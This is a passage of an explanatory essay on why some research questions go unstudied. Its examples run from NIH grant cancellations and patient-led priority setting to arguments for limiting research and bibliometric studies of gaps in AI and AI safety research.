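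The remaining losses are much smaller than those at the peak. Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) gives a total of $518 million for the NIH. In *NIH data updates*, Scott and Ross (2026) later changed how the tracker calculates these totals and added 17 cancelled, 110 frozen and 151 reinstated awards, so totals from different months are not strictly comparable.

### What the courts decided

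*Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a federal judge called the NIH's cancellations "void and illegal" and ordered it to restore hundreds of grants. In August the Supreme Court ruled that the judge had no authority to order the money paid, because such claims belonged in a different court, but it left in place his ruling against the NIH's instructions. The NIH later agreed to resume its normal review of stalled applications. But its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said in an interview that the restored grants would "no longer meet NIH priorities" when they came up for renewal, according to Black Enterprise's *NIH Agrees To Resume Grants Considerations Stalled By Trump Orders*. Most NIH grants last five years, so refusing to renew them would eventually remove the same topics without any cancellations.

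Researchers at the University of California had more success by invoking freedom of speech. An appeals court ruled in May 2026 that the government had probably violated the First Amendment, and on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*). That preserved about $59 million in grants from the NSF and the humanities endowment. The question is still open elsewhere, as another appeals court had lifted an injunction against the same executive orders (Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). In a separate case, a judge ruled in July 2026 that agencies cannot cancel existing grants merely because their priorities have changed, but the states that sued had asked only about future cancellations (Higher Ed Dive, *Trump officials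 can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*).

Neither side in these cases denies that governments may choose which research to fund. The administration argued that it may therefore support only projects that fit its perspective. The appeals court distinguished between ending a whole programme and picking out individual grants within it because of the views they seemed to express. The value-free ideal does not help settle this dispute, because it does not specify whose values should guide the choice of research agenda, or by what procedure.

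### Effects by late 2026

The damage is almost invisible in the NIH's total budget. The administration had proposed cutting it by 41 per cent for 2026, but Congress kept it at about its usual level, according to Texas Public Radio's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). A former NIH official told reporters that grants she had signed were blocked after further review by the health department, the White House or its budget office. By early July 2026 the agency was committing its money 42 days later than it had on average between 2021 and 2024. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges, finds that the NIH committed all its money by the end of both years, but to fewer grants each year, for both research projects and training.

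Cancellations also continued in July 2026, when the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which studies how to make care safer, ended at least 67 grants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies*. The health department said it had declined to continue the grants, not terminated them. The agency named antibiotic resistance as one of its priorities, but one of the grants it ended paid for a trial of careful antibiotic use in 40 hospitals. If agencies cancel research on topics they say they favour, a list of official priorities is a poor guide to what will go unstudied.

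Research has not always recovered when its funding was restored. A training programme at the University of Maryland got its grant back in July 2025, but its director told News From The States that research and teaching had slowed because everyone had spent so much time dealing with the uncertainty. Ann Cohen, who studies Alzheimer's disease in communities at high risk of it, says in the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026) that she had to cancel participants' appointments. She can't go back and collect measurements from those months. Sean Eddy of Harvard works on a subject that is not politically contentious, software that biologists around the world use to compare genetic sequences. His laboratory had more than a dozen people and has lost almost all of them. He told Texas Public Radio (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding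 new ways to punish science*, 2026) that the loss had set the work back a decade.

These accounts from people who lost funding can't show how much research is missing overall. The missing papers will be hard to count for some years, because much of what scientists published in 2025 and 2026 came from work they had finished earlier. The effect may also reach other countries. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that American public money had supported 41 per cent of the papers on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections led by researchers in sub-Saharan Africa. When they simulated withdrawing all such money from research led outside the United States, the mismatch between research and harm rose by 25 per cent within five years. The simulation assumed a more extreme policy than what had happened, and it did not allow for other countries replacing the money.

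Another obstacle is that scientists have changed the words they use. In their complaint, the researchers allege that the NIH now screens applications for 235 terms, including "gender", "equity" and "climate change", and makes applicants remove them. Arghavan Salles, a surgeon who studies sexual harassment in science, says she had to describe her work in a new application without the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual". Most of the studies described above identify topics by words in titles, abstracts or grant descriptions, so if repeated now they would show a steep fall in research on gender even if some of it continued under other names.

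### When a small share is reasonable

One objection to measuring neglect by harm is that it ignores how much good more research would do. A disease may cause great suffering but get few studies because nobody knows how to make progress on it, or because scientists have already solved the problem.

*Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* covers 64,671 papers on five eye conditions. Cataracts and errors of focus, such as short sight, caused 90.1 per cent of the harm from these conditions but were the subject of only 53.0 per cent of the research. Glaucoma and macular degeneration caused 9.0 per cent of the harm and were the subject of 45.8 per cent of the research. But glasses correct most errors of focus and a short operation removes a cataract, so most of the harm from these two conditions falls on people who can't get treatment. Doctors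 can't restore the sight that glaucoma destroys, so it makes sense for laboratories to concentrate on it, even though comparing research with harm alone would make this look like a mistake. Research on how to get glasses and surgery to poor patients may well be neglected, but a count of all papers on cataracts does not separate this research from the rest.

The objection also applies to genes. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that little-studied genes tend to be active in fewer tissues and less conserved by evolution. This makes them harder to investigate with the usual animals and methods. The properties that Stoeger and colleagues used to predict attention partly reflect how easy a gene is to study, so their model can't by itself show whether researchers neglected a gene or had good reason not to study it.

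One way to separate difficulty from other reasons a topic goes unstudied is to compare topics that are about equally difficult. Stoeger and colleagues came close to this by comparing closely related genes from the same family, which are chemically very similar. The first gene of a family, such as AKT1, had significantly more papers than the second, such as AKT2. Difficulty could explain part of this, since scientists may have numbered the easiest member first, but it varies much less within a family than between two genes chosen at random.

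Following the same topic over time also helps, because a disease's basic difficulty usually changes slowly. If scientists were weighing harm against difficulty, a disease that became more harmful should attract more research. This hardly happened in twenty years of global disease data. The exception is Covid-19. The share of disease research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3 per cent in 2019 to between 12 and 14 per cent in the next two years, so scientists can change topics quickly when there is enough money and urgency. Schmallenbach and colleagues suggest that they usually don't because changing topics sets a scientist back and training takes years. These are good reasons for individuals to stay where they are, but they are not evidence that the neglected diseases are intractable.

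Better evidence comes from cases where funding appears or disappears for reasons unrelated to a topic's promise. Gun research grew when Congress paid for it, so it is unlikely that difficulty alone had kept it small. The NIH cancellations are more informative because reviewers had already judged the topics workable. Every cancelled project had passed two rounds of review by other scientists, in a competition where only about one application in five succeeds. Whether a project got its funding back depended partly on which lawsuit covered it, so researchers could compare the output of restored and unrestored projects on similar topics, as long as they allowed for the disruption to the restored ones.

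A randomized experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. Richardson and colleagues suggest one in which papers on large-scale experiments name some randomly chosen hits in their abstracts, even if the authors have not investigated those genes further. If other scientists then studied the chosen genes more often, this would show that the others had been neglected merely because they were unfamiliar. To learn whether the neglected genes were worth studying, researchers would have to follow the new work for several years and compare its results with those for widely studied genes.

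## How neglected questions get studied, and which should stay unstudied

Identifying a neglected question is not enough to get it studied. Patients, residents, charities and legislators have all tried to fill gaps in research, and they have generally done best when they controlled something that researchers or companies needed, such as money, volunteers or permission to sell a product.

### AIDS patients and clinical trials

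Clinical trials need patients who will join and follow the rules, which gave American AIDS activists some power over researchers. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they used it. In the mid-1980s they mainly attacked the Food and Drug Administration for approving drugs too slowly, and set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven treatments. They later realized that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. In 1990 more than 1,000 people demonstrated at NIH headquarters.

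Demonstrations got the activists a hearing, but they also had to be able to argue about trial design. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. One virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the mistakes in Harrington's first talk, but that Harrington had since become a sophisticated and important contributor.

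The main dispute was about who could join a trial. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible and had not taken other drugs, because then any difference in their health was more likely to come from the treatment. Terry Sutton, who had an eye infection that threatened to blind him, wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The rules excluded him because he had already tried another drug for the infection.

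Activists argued that such rules could spoil the data they were supposed to protect. Some trials could not recruit enough patients, and some patients lied to get in or secretly took other drugs. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on trials at Yale, had already distinguished in 1983 between "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, and "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice. The activists used his distinction to argue for pragmatic trials. They also wanted trials to include women, minorities and people who injected drugs. They said this would be fairer and would show how well a drug worked in everyone who was going to take it.

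Researchers broadened trial entry rules, recruited more varied patients and let them take other medicines. Activists gained votes on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and helped widen the official definition of AIDS to cover conditions that affect women. These changes affected how researchers studied AIDS more than whether they studied it. Epstein explains how the activists became credible, but does not measure whether the new trials led to better treatment.

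Other patients may find it hard to copy the AIDS activists. Gay communities already had political organizations and could raise money, and many of their members were doctors, scientists or other professionals. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. Some of them later came to favour tightly controlled, "fastidious" trials because they wanted firm evidence about drugs whose benefits were in doubt. Other activists accused them of losing touch with patients. One activist later said that she had represented only activists, not people with AIDS.

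### Research outside the usual institutions

Some groups do the missing research themselves, as the Louisiana residents did with their air samplers. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, describes associations of patients with rare diseases that collect members' accounts of their symptoms and treatments, pay for small projects, and connect researchers in different countries. A country may have very few patients with a rare disease, so an association that can find them is valuable to scientists. Environmental and consumer groups have also studied the risks of nanotechnology, and Wehling credits them with helping to put those risks on the official research agenda. His examples show that groups like these can get neglected questions studied, but not how often they succeed.

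Community laboratories offer biologists another way to work outside universities and companies. Eireiner (2025), in *Extra-institutional science*, found that many of their users hope to study socially relevant questions. But of the 152 people who answered her survey, 76 per cent had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one, and more than half worked or had worked in academia. The survey was open to anyone and may not be representative, but it suggests that these laboratories do more to free trained biologists from their funders than to help people without training.

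### Priorities set by patients and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions they most want researchers to answer. It was founded partly because of a 2000 study on osteoarthritis of the knee, which found that most published research on treatments tested drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted more research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping.

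In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (2015), Crowe, Fenton and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across 14 of the Alliance's partnerships. Drugs made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37 per cent of those in a sample of non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. Part of the difference may arise because the register used for the comparison consists mostly of clinical trials, and researchers may study some non-drug treatments in other ways. But the gap between the commercial trials and the priorities is too large for this to explain much of it.

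Each partnership deals with one condition or type of care and cannot take commercial funding. According to Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, it works in eight steps:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group.
2. The group runs a survey asking what people want research to answer.
3. It sorts the replies into a list of 40 to 70 questions.
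4. It checks that nobody has already answered them, and a second survey cuts the list to 20 or 30.
5. A workshop of patients, carers and clinicians agrees on a top ten.
6. The partnership publishes both lists.
7. It tries to persuade funders and researchers to act on them.
8. It monitors the results.

The last two steps are recent additions and less developed than the others. Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew about 25 partnerships. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority. Researchers tended to cite a top ten in support of a study they already wanted to do. The Lyme disease partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later nobody in Britain had studied its priorities.

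There have also been successes. A partnership on asthma led to a trial of breathing exercises, a topic that a leading lung researcher said would never otherwise have emerged as a popular one. In another case, a public funder responded to a priority about incontinence in disabled children by asking for a survey of health service practice. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families did at home. The researchers who won the grant had included this point in their application, and two of the parents joined the study as co-investigators.

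Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* followed 525 top-ten questions and found that 17 per cent had led to funded research and 45 per cent to follow-up work of some kind. Questions near the top of a list were more likely to get funding, as were those that specified the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. The study did not compare these questions with similar ones that had not made a top ten, so some of the 17 per cent might have been funded anyway.

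A more recent paper by Bish, Gibson and colleagues, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (2026), matched 452 British grants, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 priorities of a partnership on children's cancer. Effective and kinder treatments were an aim of 365 studies, which received £94.2 million. Five priorities received no funding, including better experiences in hospital, which the children themselves had put first.

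This doesn't quite test whether funders followed the list, because the grants go back to January 2020 and the partnership only began collecting questions that year. The priority on treatments is also so broad that laboratory research on how tumours develop can count towards it. The children's priority mentions improvements such as better food, toys and internet access, which a hospital can provide without a research grant. It is harder to excuse the neglect of other priorities, such as the long-term effects of the antibiotics, painkillers and laxatives that children receive alongside cancer treatment, which nobody can learn without research.

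A network of researchers in children's emergency medicine in Britain and Ireland had more success with a list it drew up in 2015. It collected 60 questions from its own members, without involving patients or families, and says its studies have addressed most of the initial priorities (*Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*). Its members may have chosen easier questions, or ones they already meant to study. But they could also do the research themselves, whereas most of the Alliance's partnerships depend on persuading someone else to do it.

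### Research required by law

Legislators can give companies a reason to study neglected questions. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it. This puts part of the burden of proof on industry, as campaigners against chlorine wanted. But regulators still assess most chemicals one at a time, and companies still produce much of the evidence about their own products.

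Laws can also reward research or set conditions on public money. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives a company that develops a drug for a rare disease seven years of exclusive rights to sell that drug for that disease. In 1993 Congress required clinical research funded by the NIH to include women and members of minority groups, which AIDS activists had been demanding for AIDS trials. But campaigners who rely on legislators can lose their gains when politics changes, as happened with federal research on gun violence.

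### What happens to the results

Hess warned that even after neglected research is completed, other scientists may stigmatize it. Frickel and colleagues repeat his warning but do not measure how often it happens. Some suspicion is understandable, because a group that badly wants a particular answer may do poor research to get it. A fair test would compare how scientists receive studies that campaigners wanted with how they receive studies of similar quality that nobody outside the field had asked for.

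The organizers of a 1992 conference on Lyme disease rejected several presentations, then reinstated them after patients' groups objected. One member of the programme committee was still not persuaded that the work was any good, and told *Science* that "nonscience doesn't belong at a scientific meeting".

AIDS activists avoided much of this by learning to argue like researchers. That approach has a drawback when the usual methods helped cause the gap, as the Louisiana residents found when officials judged their air samples by the existing standards.

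### Who may name a gap

Not everyone affected by a disease wants to influence research on it. At the British breast cancer charity that Gibbon studied, one woman began raising money after reading about the charity in a magazine during her chemotherapy. She wanted to give something back, and said doing so had given her a new life. Most supporters trusted the scientists to choose the questions, and many thought giving patients a say might lower the standard of the research. A few wanted scientific training so that nobody could dismiss them.

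Only a minority of campaigners press for research on environmental causes of breast cancer, and Frickel and colleagues suggest that most of the others may think it isn't worth pursuing. Gibbon's interviews don't quite support this, because a woman who lets scientists choose what to study has not judged the topic worthless. Her deference is also weak evidence that the scientists chose well. Scientists may study the topic anyway, since geneticists have become more interested in how genes and the environment interact.

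Governments sometimes seek the public's view of a technology by inviting citizens with no stake in it to study it and write a joint report. Wehling thinks this excludes the people with the most to contribute. Citizens who arrive knowing little tend to adopt the experts' framing of the issue, and they have little reason to keep pressing it after the meeting ends. Patients' associations and environmental groups know more and persist for years. In his view, their interest in the result does not make their participation illegitimate.

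Companies have interests and knowledge too, so Wehling's argument could help them as much as it helps patients. It works best for identifying gaps, because someone with a strong interest in a question may be the first to notice that nobody has studied it, and others can check whether that is true. Interests are more of a problem when dividing a limited budget, because every group can make a good case for its own disease.

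### Well-ordered science and scientists' autonomy

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard for dividing the research budget. He imagines people who represent the different outlooks in a society meeting to decide what science should study. They start with their own wishes, then learn from experts what research might achieve and from one another what each group needs. A parent might learn why a promising drug needs years of laboratory work, and a cancer researcher might learn how miserable children are in hospital. They revise their wishes and agree on the results they most want, and experts estimate which projects are likely to produce them. Kitcher calls science *well ordered* in its choice of questions if it studies what this group would have chosen, even if no such meeting takes place.

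Kitcher's standard explains why neither a simple vote nor the funder's preference is good enough. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what the imagined group would choose. A critic of gene research and a geneticist can both claim the group would agree with them, and no measurement would show which of them is right. In real meetings that try to imitate the group, citizens may adopt the experts' assumptions, as Wehling describes. The experts can also tell citizens only about questions the experts themselves have thought of.

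Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought scientists should choose their own problems. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he compares them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest when everyone works in sight of the others and can respond whenever somebody fits a piece. A manager who assigned the pieces in advance would slow them down, because nobody can foresee which piece will fit next.

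Polanyi also thought it hopeless to steer basic research towards practical benefits. He recalled that he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The bomb came from an enormous planned project, but nobody in 1905 could have commissioned the theory for that purpose. One person who had led a James Lind partnership similarly told Staley and colleagues that patients would never raise some basic scientific questions that might be vital to medical progress.

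The jigsaw comparison is flawed because the order in which people finish a puzzle does not matter, while it matters a great deal to patients whether scientists study their disease now or in thirty years. Scientists who respond only to one another's results may also keep adding to the most studied areas, as geneticists have done with familiar genes.

Crowe and colleagues describe a comparison of British trials that non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and charities mostly funded trials that researchers had proposed, and these concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. Health departments and the health service mostly chose topics first and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. The two kinds of funder had different responsibilities, and a more varied set of trials isn't necessarily more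 valuable. But the comparison adds some evidence to this dispute that scientists left to themselves will neglect useful clinical questions. It offers little evidence about basic research, where Polanyi's argument is strongest.

### Questions to leave alone

Campaigners also ask for less research. Frickel and colleagues mention calls to halt work on weapons, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Some limits apply only to the method. The Nuremberg Code, for example, forbids experiments on people without their consent, but scientists may study the same question in another way.

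In other cases the experiment itself may be dangerous. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating harmful new microbes. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed that most of this work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. The pause therefore mostly delayed answers. The participants, mainly scientists, concentrated on laboratory safety and largely set aside how people might use the technology.

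Kitcher makes a more controversial argument about research into whether races or sexes differ in natural ability. He argues that if people come to believe a disadvantaged group is naturally less able, they will treat its members worse, but that evidence against a difference will do the group little good. He adds that the evidence is likely to be ambiguous and that existing prejudice will lead people to see a difference in it. Suppose, for illustration, that belief in a difference does ten units of harm and a convincing refutation does one unit of good. The research then does more harm than good on average if there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that people will end up believing in the difference.

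He concludes that scientists have a moral duty not to do such research, but he opposes a legal ban, which would make people suspect that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth. The philosopher Janet Kourany goes further in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016). She argues that scientists have claimed for centuries that women and Black people are intellectually inferior, that these claims have persisted despite repeated correction, and that publishing them does documented harm. Since society already restricts research to protect people in other ways, she supports tighter restrictions on this research.

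One objection is that such limits themselves produce ignorance. If the people who care most about harm stop studying group differences, they leave the subject to those who care less, and nobody corrects the next error. Limits would also weaken the argument that scientists have looked for innate differences in ability and have not established them, once everyone knows that scientists have stopped looking. Kourany could answer that corrections have had centuries to work. But her own case depends on research into how claims about differences affect people, so any restriction would have to allow that research.

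People who set limits to protect others can misjudge what those people want. American research ethics had long focused on protecting patients from risky experiments, but AIDS activists demanded the right to take the risk. Members of a group that research might stigmatize could reasonably disagree with one another, and with philosophers, about whether they want it done.

The case for limiting research is stronger when the experiment could injure people directly than when the harm depends on how the public interprets the results. It also matters whether anyone can challenge the decision. The scientists at Asilomar published their reasons and the conditions under which work could resume. The researchers Kempner interviewed privately decided to avoid contentious studies, so the people who might have benefited had no public decision to challenge.

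## Gaps in AI and AI safety research

The tobacco and sugar industries mostly paid outside scientists to study their products. The largest AI companies do much of the research themselves, and they own the most powerful computers, the models and the records of how people use those models. This gives them unusual influence over which questions anyone in the field can study.

### Who chooses the questions

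Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use. Academics therefore spend much of their time examining or improving the kinds of model that companies have already built. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) describe academics as "tailing" industry.

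A few conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, also have a lot of influence, because careers depend on getting papers accepted there and authors write to please the reviewers. Benchmark makers have a lot of influence too. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks used to score models, and researchers who get the top score gain reputation and sometimes money, even if the score is a poor measure of how well the model works in practice. A benchmark for insulting language is fairly easy to build, because people can label a single answer as insulting or not. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to benchmark, because it develops over many conversations and can't be identified from a single answer.

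According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), government safety institutes, research non-profits and AI companies decide which risks get benchmarks. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Nearly all of these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. Silva argues that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and so which research gets funded and published. But companies could also be writing their frameworks around risks that researchers already study.

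### Values and topics before ChatGPT

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, generalization (working on new data) in 89 and efficiency in 84. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Only 15 papers justified how the project met a need in society, and only two mentioned that it might do harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019.

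These numbers are based on what authors wrote, which is not quite the same as what they studied. A faster training method may help doctors even if the paper doesn't mention medicine, and authors may leave out such uses because conference papers are short. The study still shows that authors could succeed without explaining why anyone outside the field should want their work.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the diversity of topics in AI research. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics. They measured diversity in several ways because the word can mean different things. If nine in ten papers are about deep learning and the rest cover many very different subjects, the field is diverse by a measure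 based only on how different the topics are, but not by one that also includes how evenly papers are spread across them.

"A Narrowing of AI Research?" concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, although the number of papers had grown very fast. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Companies specialized in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did relatively little research on other methods, ethics or applications in health.

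Researchers can sensibly concentrate on a method that works, but they risk never learning what other methods might have achieved. Deep learning itself was once a neglected alternative. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but it became practical only in the 2010s, partly because of chips developed for video games.

Later studies mostly point the same way. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also finds more varied topics in academic papers, and reports that papers with even one industry author tend to be on topics closer to industry's interests. Companies may draw academics towards their own topics, or may choose co-authors who already work on them. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds unusually little collaboration between academics and companies in AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, but leaves open whether their topics are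 diverging.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, has grown more than any other subject in AI research. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that it accounted for about 15 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and about half in 2025. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace a similar shift towards language models across 77 computer science conferences. The shift is large, but generative AI is a broad label that can cover very different research questions.

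Word counts can also exaggerate how much research has narrowed. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), the health and life sciences seemed to lose variety quickly after 2022. Much of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had become more alike in format rather than subject.

### Before and after release

A model that behaves well in a laboratory can still cause problems once millions of people use it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked how much research deals with what happens after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as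 safety and reliability research.

The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, getting a model to behave as its makers intend. Most of this work happens before release. Research on bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use. They counted a paper as half an OpenAI paper if half of its authors came from OpenAI. This method gave totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers, which were used to calculate the rates in the last two columns.

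| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University rate per 1,000 | Company rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
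| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, since only 4 per cent of company papers deal with any of them, but the figure for universities is only 6 per cent. Most of the difference comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to factual and coding errors, which customers notice and complain about. The two groups did about equally little research on persuasion and addictive features. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation if universities leave out much the same subjects.

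The searches probably missed some relevant papers. The search for medicine used only a few terms, such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper about diagnosing patients. The sample also leaves out system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model and many of their own safety tests. Companies also don't publish all their research. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Some of what looks undone may therefore be unseen science, like DuPont's studies of PFOA.

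### What counts as safety

Two counts from 2026 give very different pictures of safety research, mainly because they define it differently. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5 per cent (about 35 papers a year) to 6.4 per cent (about 1,300), overtaking the share on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

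However, Silva assigned each paper to a single category. Ethics covered research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally go under ethics, so part of the contrast comes from how the papers were sorted.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords and treated discrimination and hate speech as part of safety. By their count, this topic and false or misleading information were the two largest safety topics at the leading conferences. They also put safety's share of all papers in 2025 at about 12 per cent, almost double Silva's figure. Whether AI safety neglects discrimination depends a great deal on which papers count as safety research.

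Another of Silva's findings depends less on definitions. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55 per cent appeared at three conferences on ethics and society, which published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Papers on race therefore made up about 8 per cent of the papers at those conferences and less than 0.2 per cent of those elsewhere. Specialist conferences attract specialist papers, but the separation matters if the people who build models mostly go to other conferences and never see this research.

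Chalkidis and Søgaard were mainly interested in how AI affects its users' minds. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on cognitive and mental health. In their whole sample, which starts in 2022, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because a machine does the work. The technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, also contained little about these risks. Psychologists and doctors do study them and publish elsewhere, and Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss several of their studies, but those researchers can't redesign the product. Strauss and colleagues, who used a different sample, found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots.

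Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of measuring such harms, the lack of laws about them, and the weak financial incentive for companies to develop an assistant that encourages people to use it less. They admit that this list rests largely on their own perception.

Strauss and colleagues also give an ideological cause. They argue that concern about human extinction has drawn attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. This may be true of some companies, but not of all safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's literature, found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error without letting it do damage along the way. Someone who wants a warehouse robot to avoid hitting people needs this research whether or not they worry about extinction.

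### A single goal for the field

Many AI researchers and companies say they are working towards "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually meaning a system that can do most of what people can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this goal crowds out others. Researchers define AGI differently, so the shared term hides that they want different things. Any definition also involves a choice about what is valuable. In 2018, for example, OpenAI defined AGI in terms of outperforming people at most "economically valuable work". Under that definition, an AI system getting better at tasks nobody pays for hardly counts as progress.

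Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think the goal of building AGI narrows the range of people who choose the research questions. Current attempts need enormous computing power, which favours a few companies. Aiming for a system meant to replace experts in every field can make it seem less necessary to consult those experts while building it. Communities that will live with the results have even less say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals and pursue many of them at once, with more disciplines and communities helping to choose them.

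Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think a better definition of AGI would be enough. Some researchers have proposed defining levels of AGI and linking them to particular risks, which would make the disagreements more visible. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the usual reason for adopting AGI as a goal is to have one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to fix.

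A supporter of AGI could add that a general system might serve many neglected purposes, including some that nobody would fund separately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly answer this with the idea of "generality debt", which developers build up when they rely on a system being general and put off deciding what it should be good at and checking that it is. For instance, a general model may turn out to translate a minority language well, but somebody still has to test it with its speakers.

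The argument for dropping the term "AGI" would be stronger with evidence of particular projects that lost out. Its proponents do not count any, and they say that AGI aggravates existing problems, such as chasing benchmark scores. Dropping the term might therefore change less than they hope, since companies would still own most of the computers.

### What outsiders can't study

Universities could not fill some gaps even if they all wanted to, because they lack the data that AI companies hold. A company can see what people ask its product, how the product answers and what goes wrong, and it has the results of its internal tests. Outsiders have public databases of incidents, collections of chats that are old or heavily summarized, and what they can learn by testing the released product. According to Strauss and colleagues, partnerships that give academics more access usually restrict what they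 can see and require the company's approval to publish.

A chatbot with more reported incidents can have a lower incident rate if people use it more. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents involving one chatbot and 10 involving another. If people had 800 million conversations with the first and 100 million with the second, the first has half the incident rate, at 5 per 100 million conversations against 10. Only the companies know the number of conversations, and they may also know of incidents that never reached the database.

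An outside researcher could test for dependence by asking volunteers to use a chatbot every day for a month. That might reveal an average effect, but a few hundred volunteers would probably include very few of the people at greatest risk. Finding those people requires searching the records of millions of users. This is undoable science for outsiders, like testing every chlorinated chemical, but the chatbot's company could do it.

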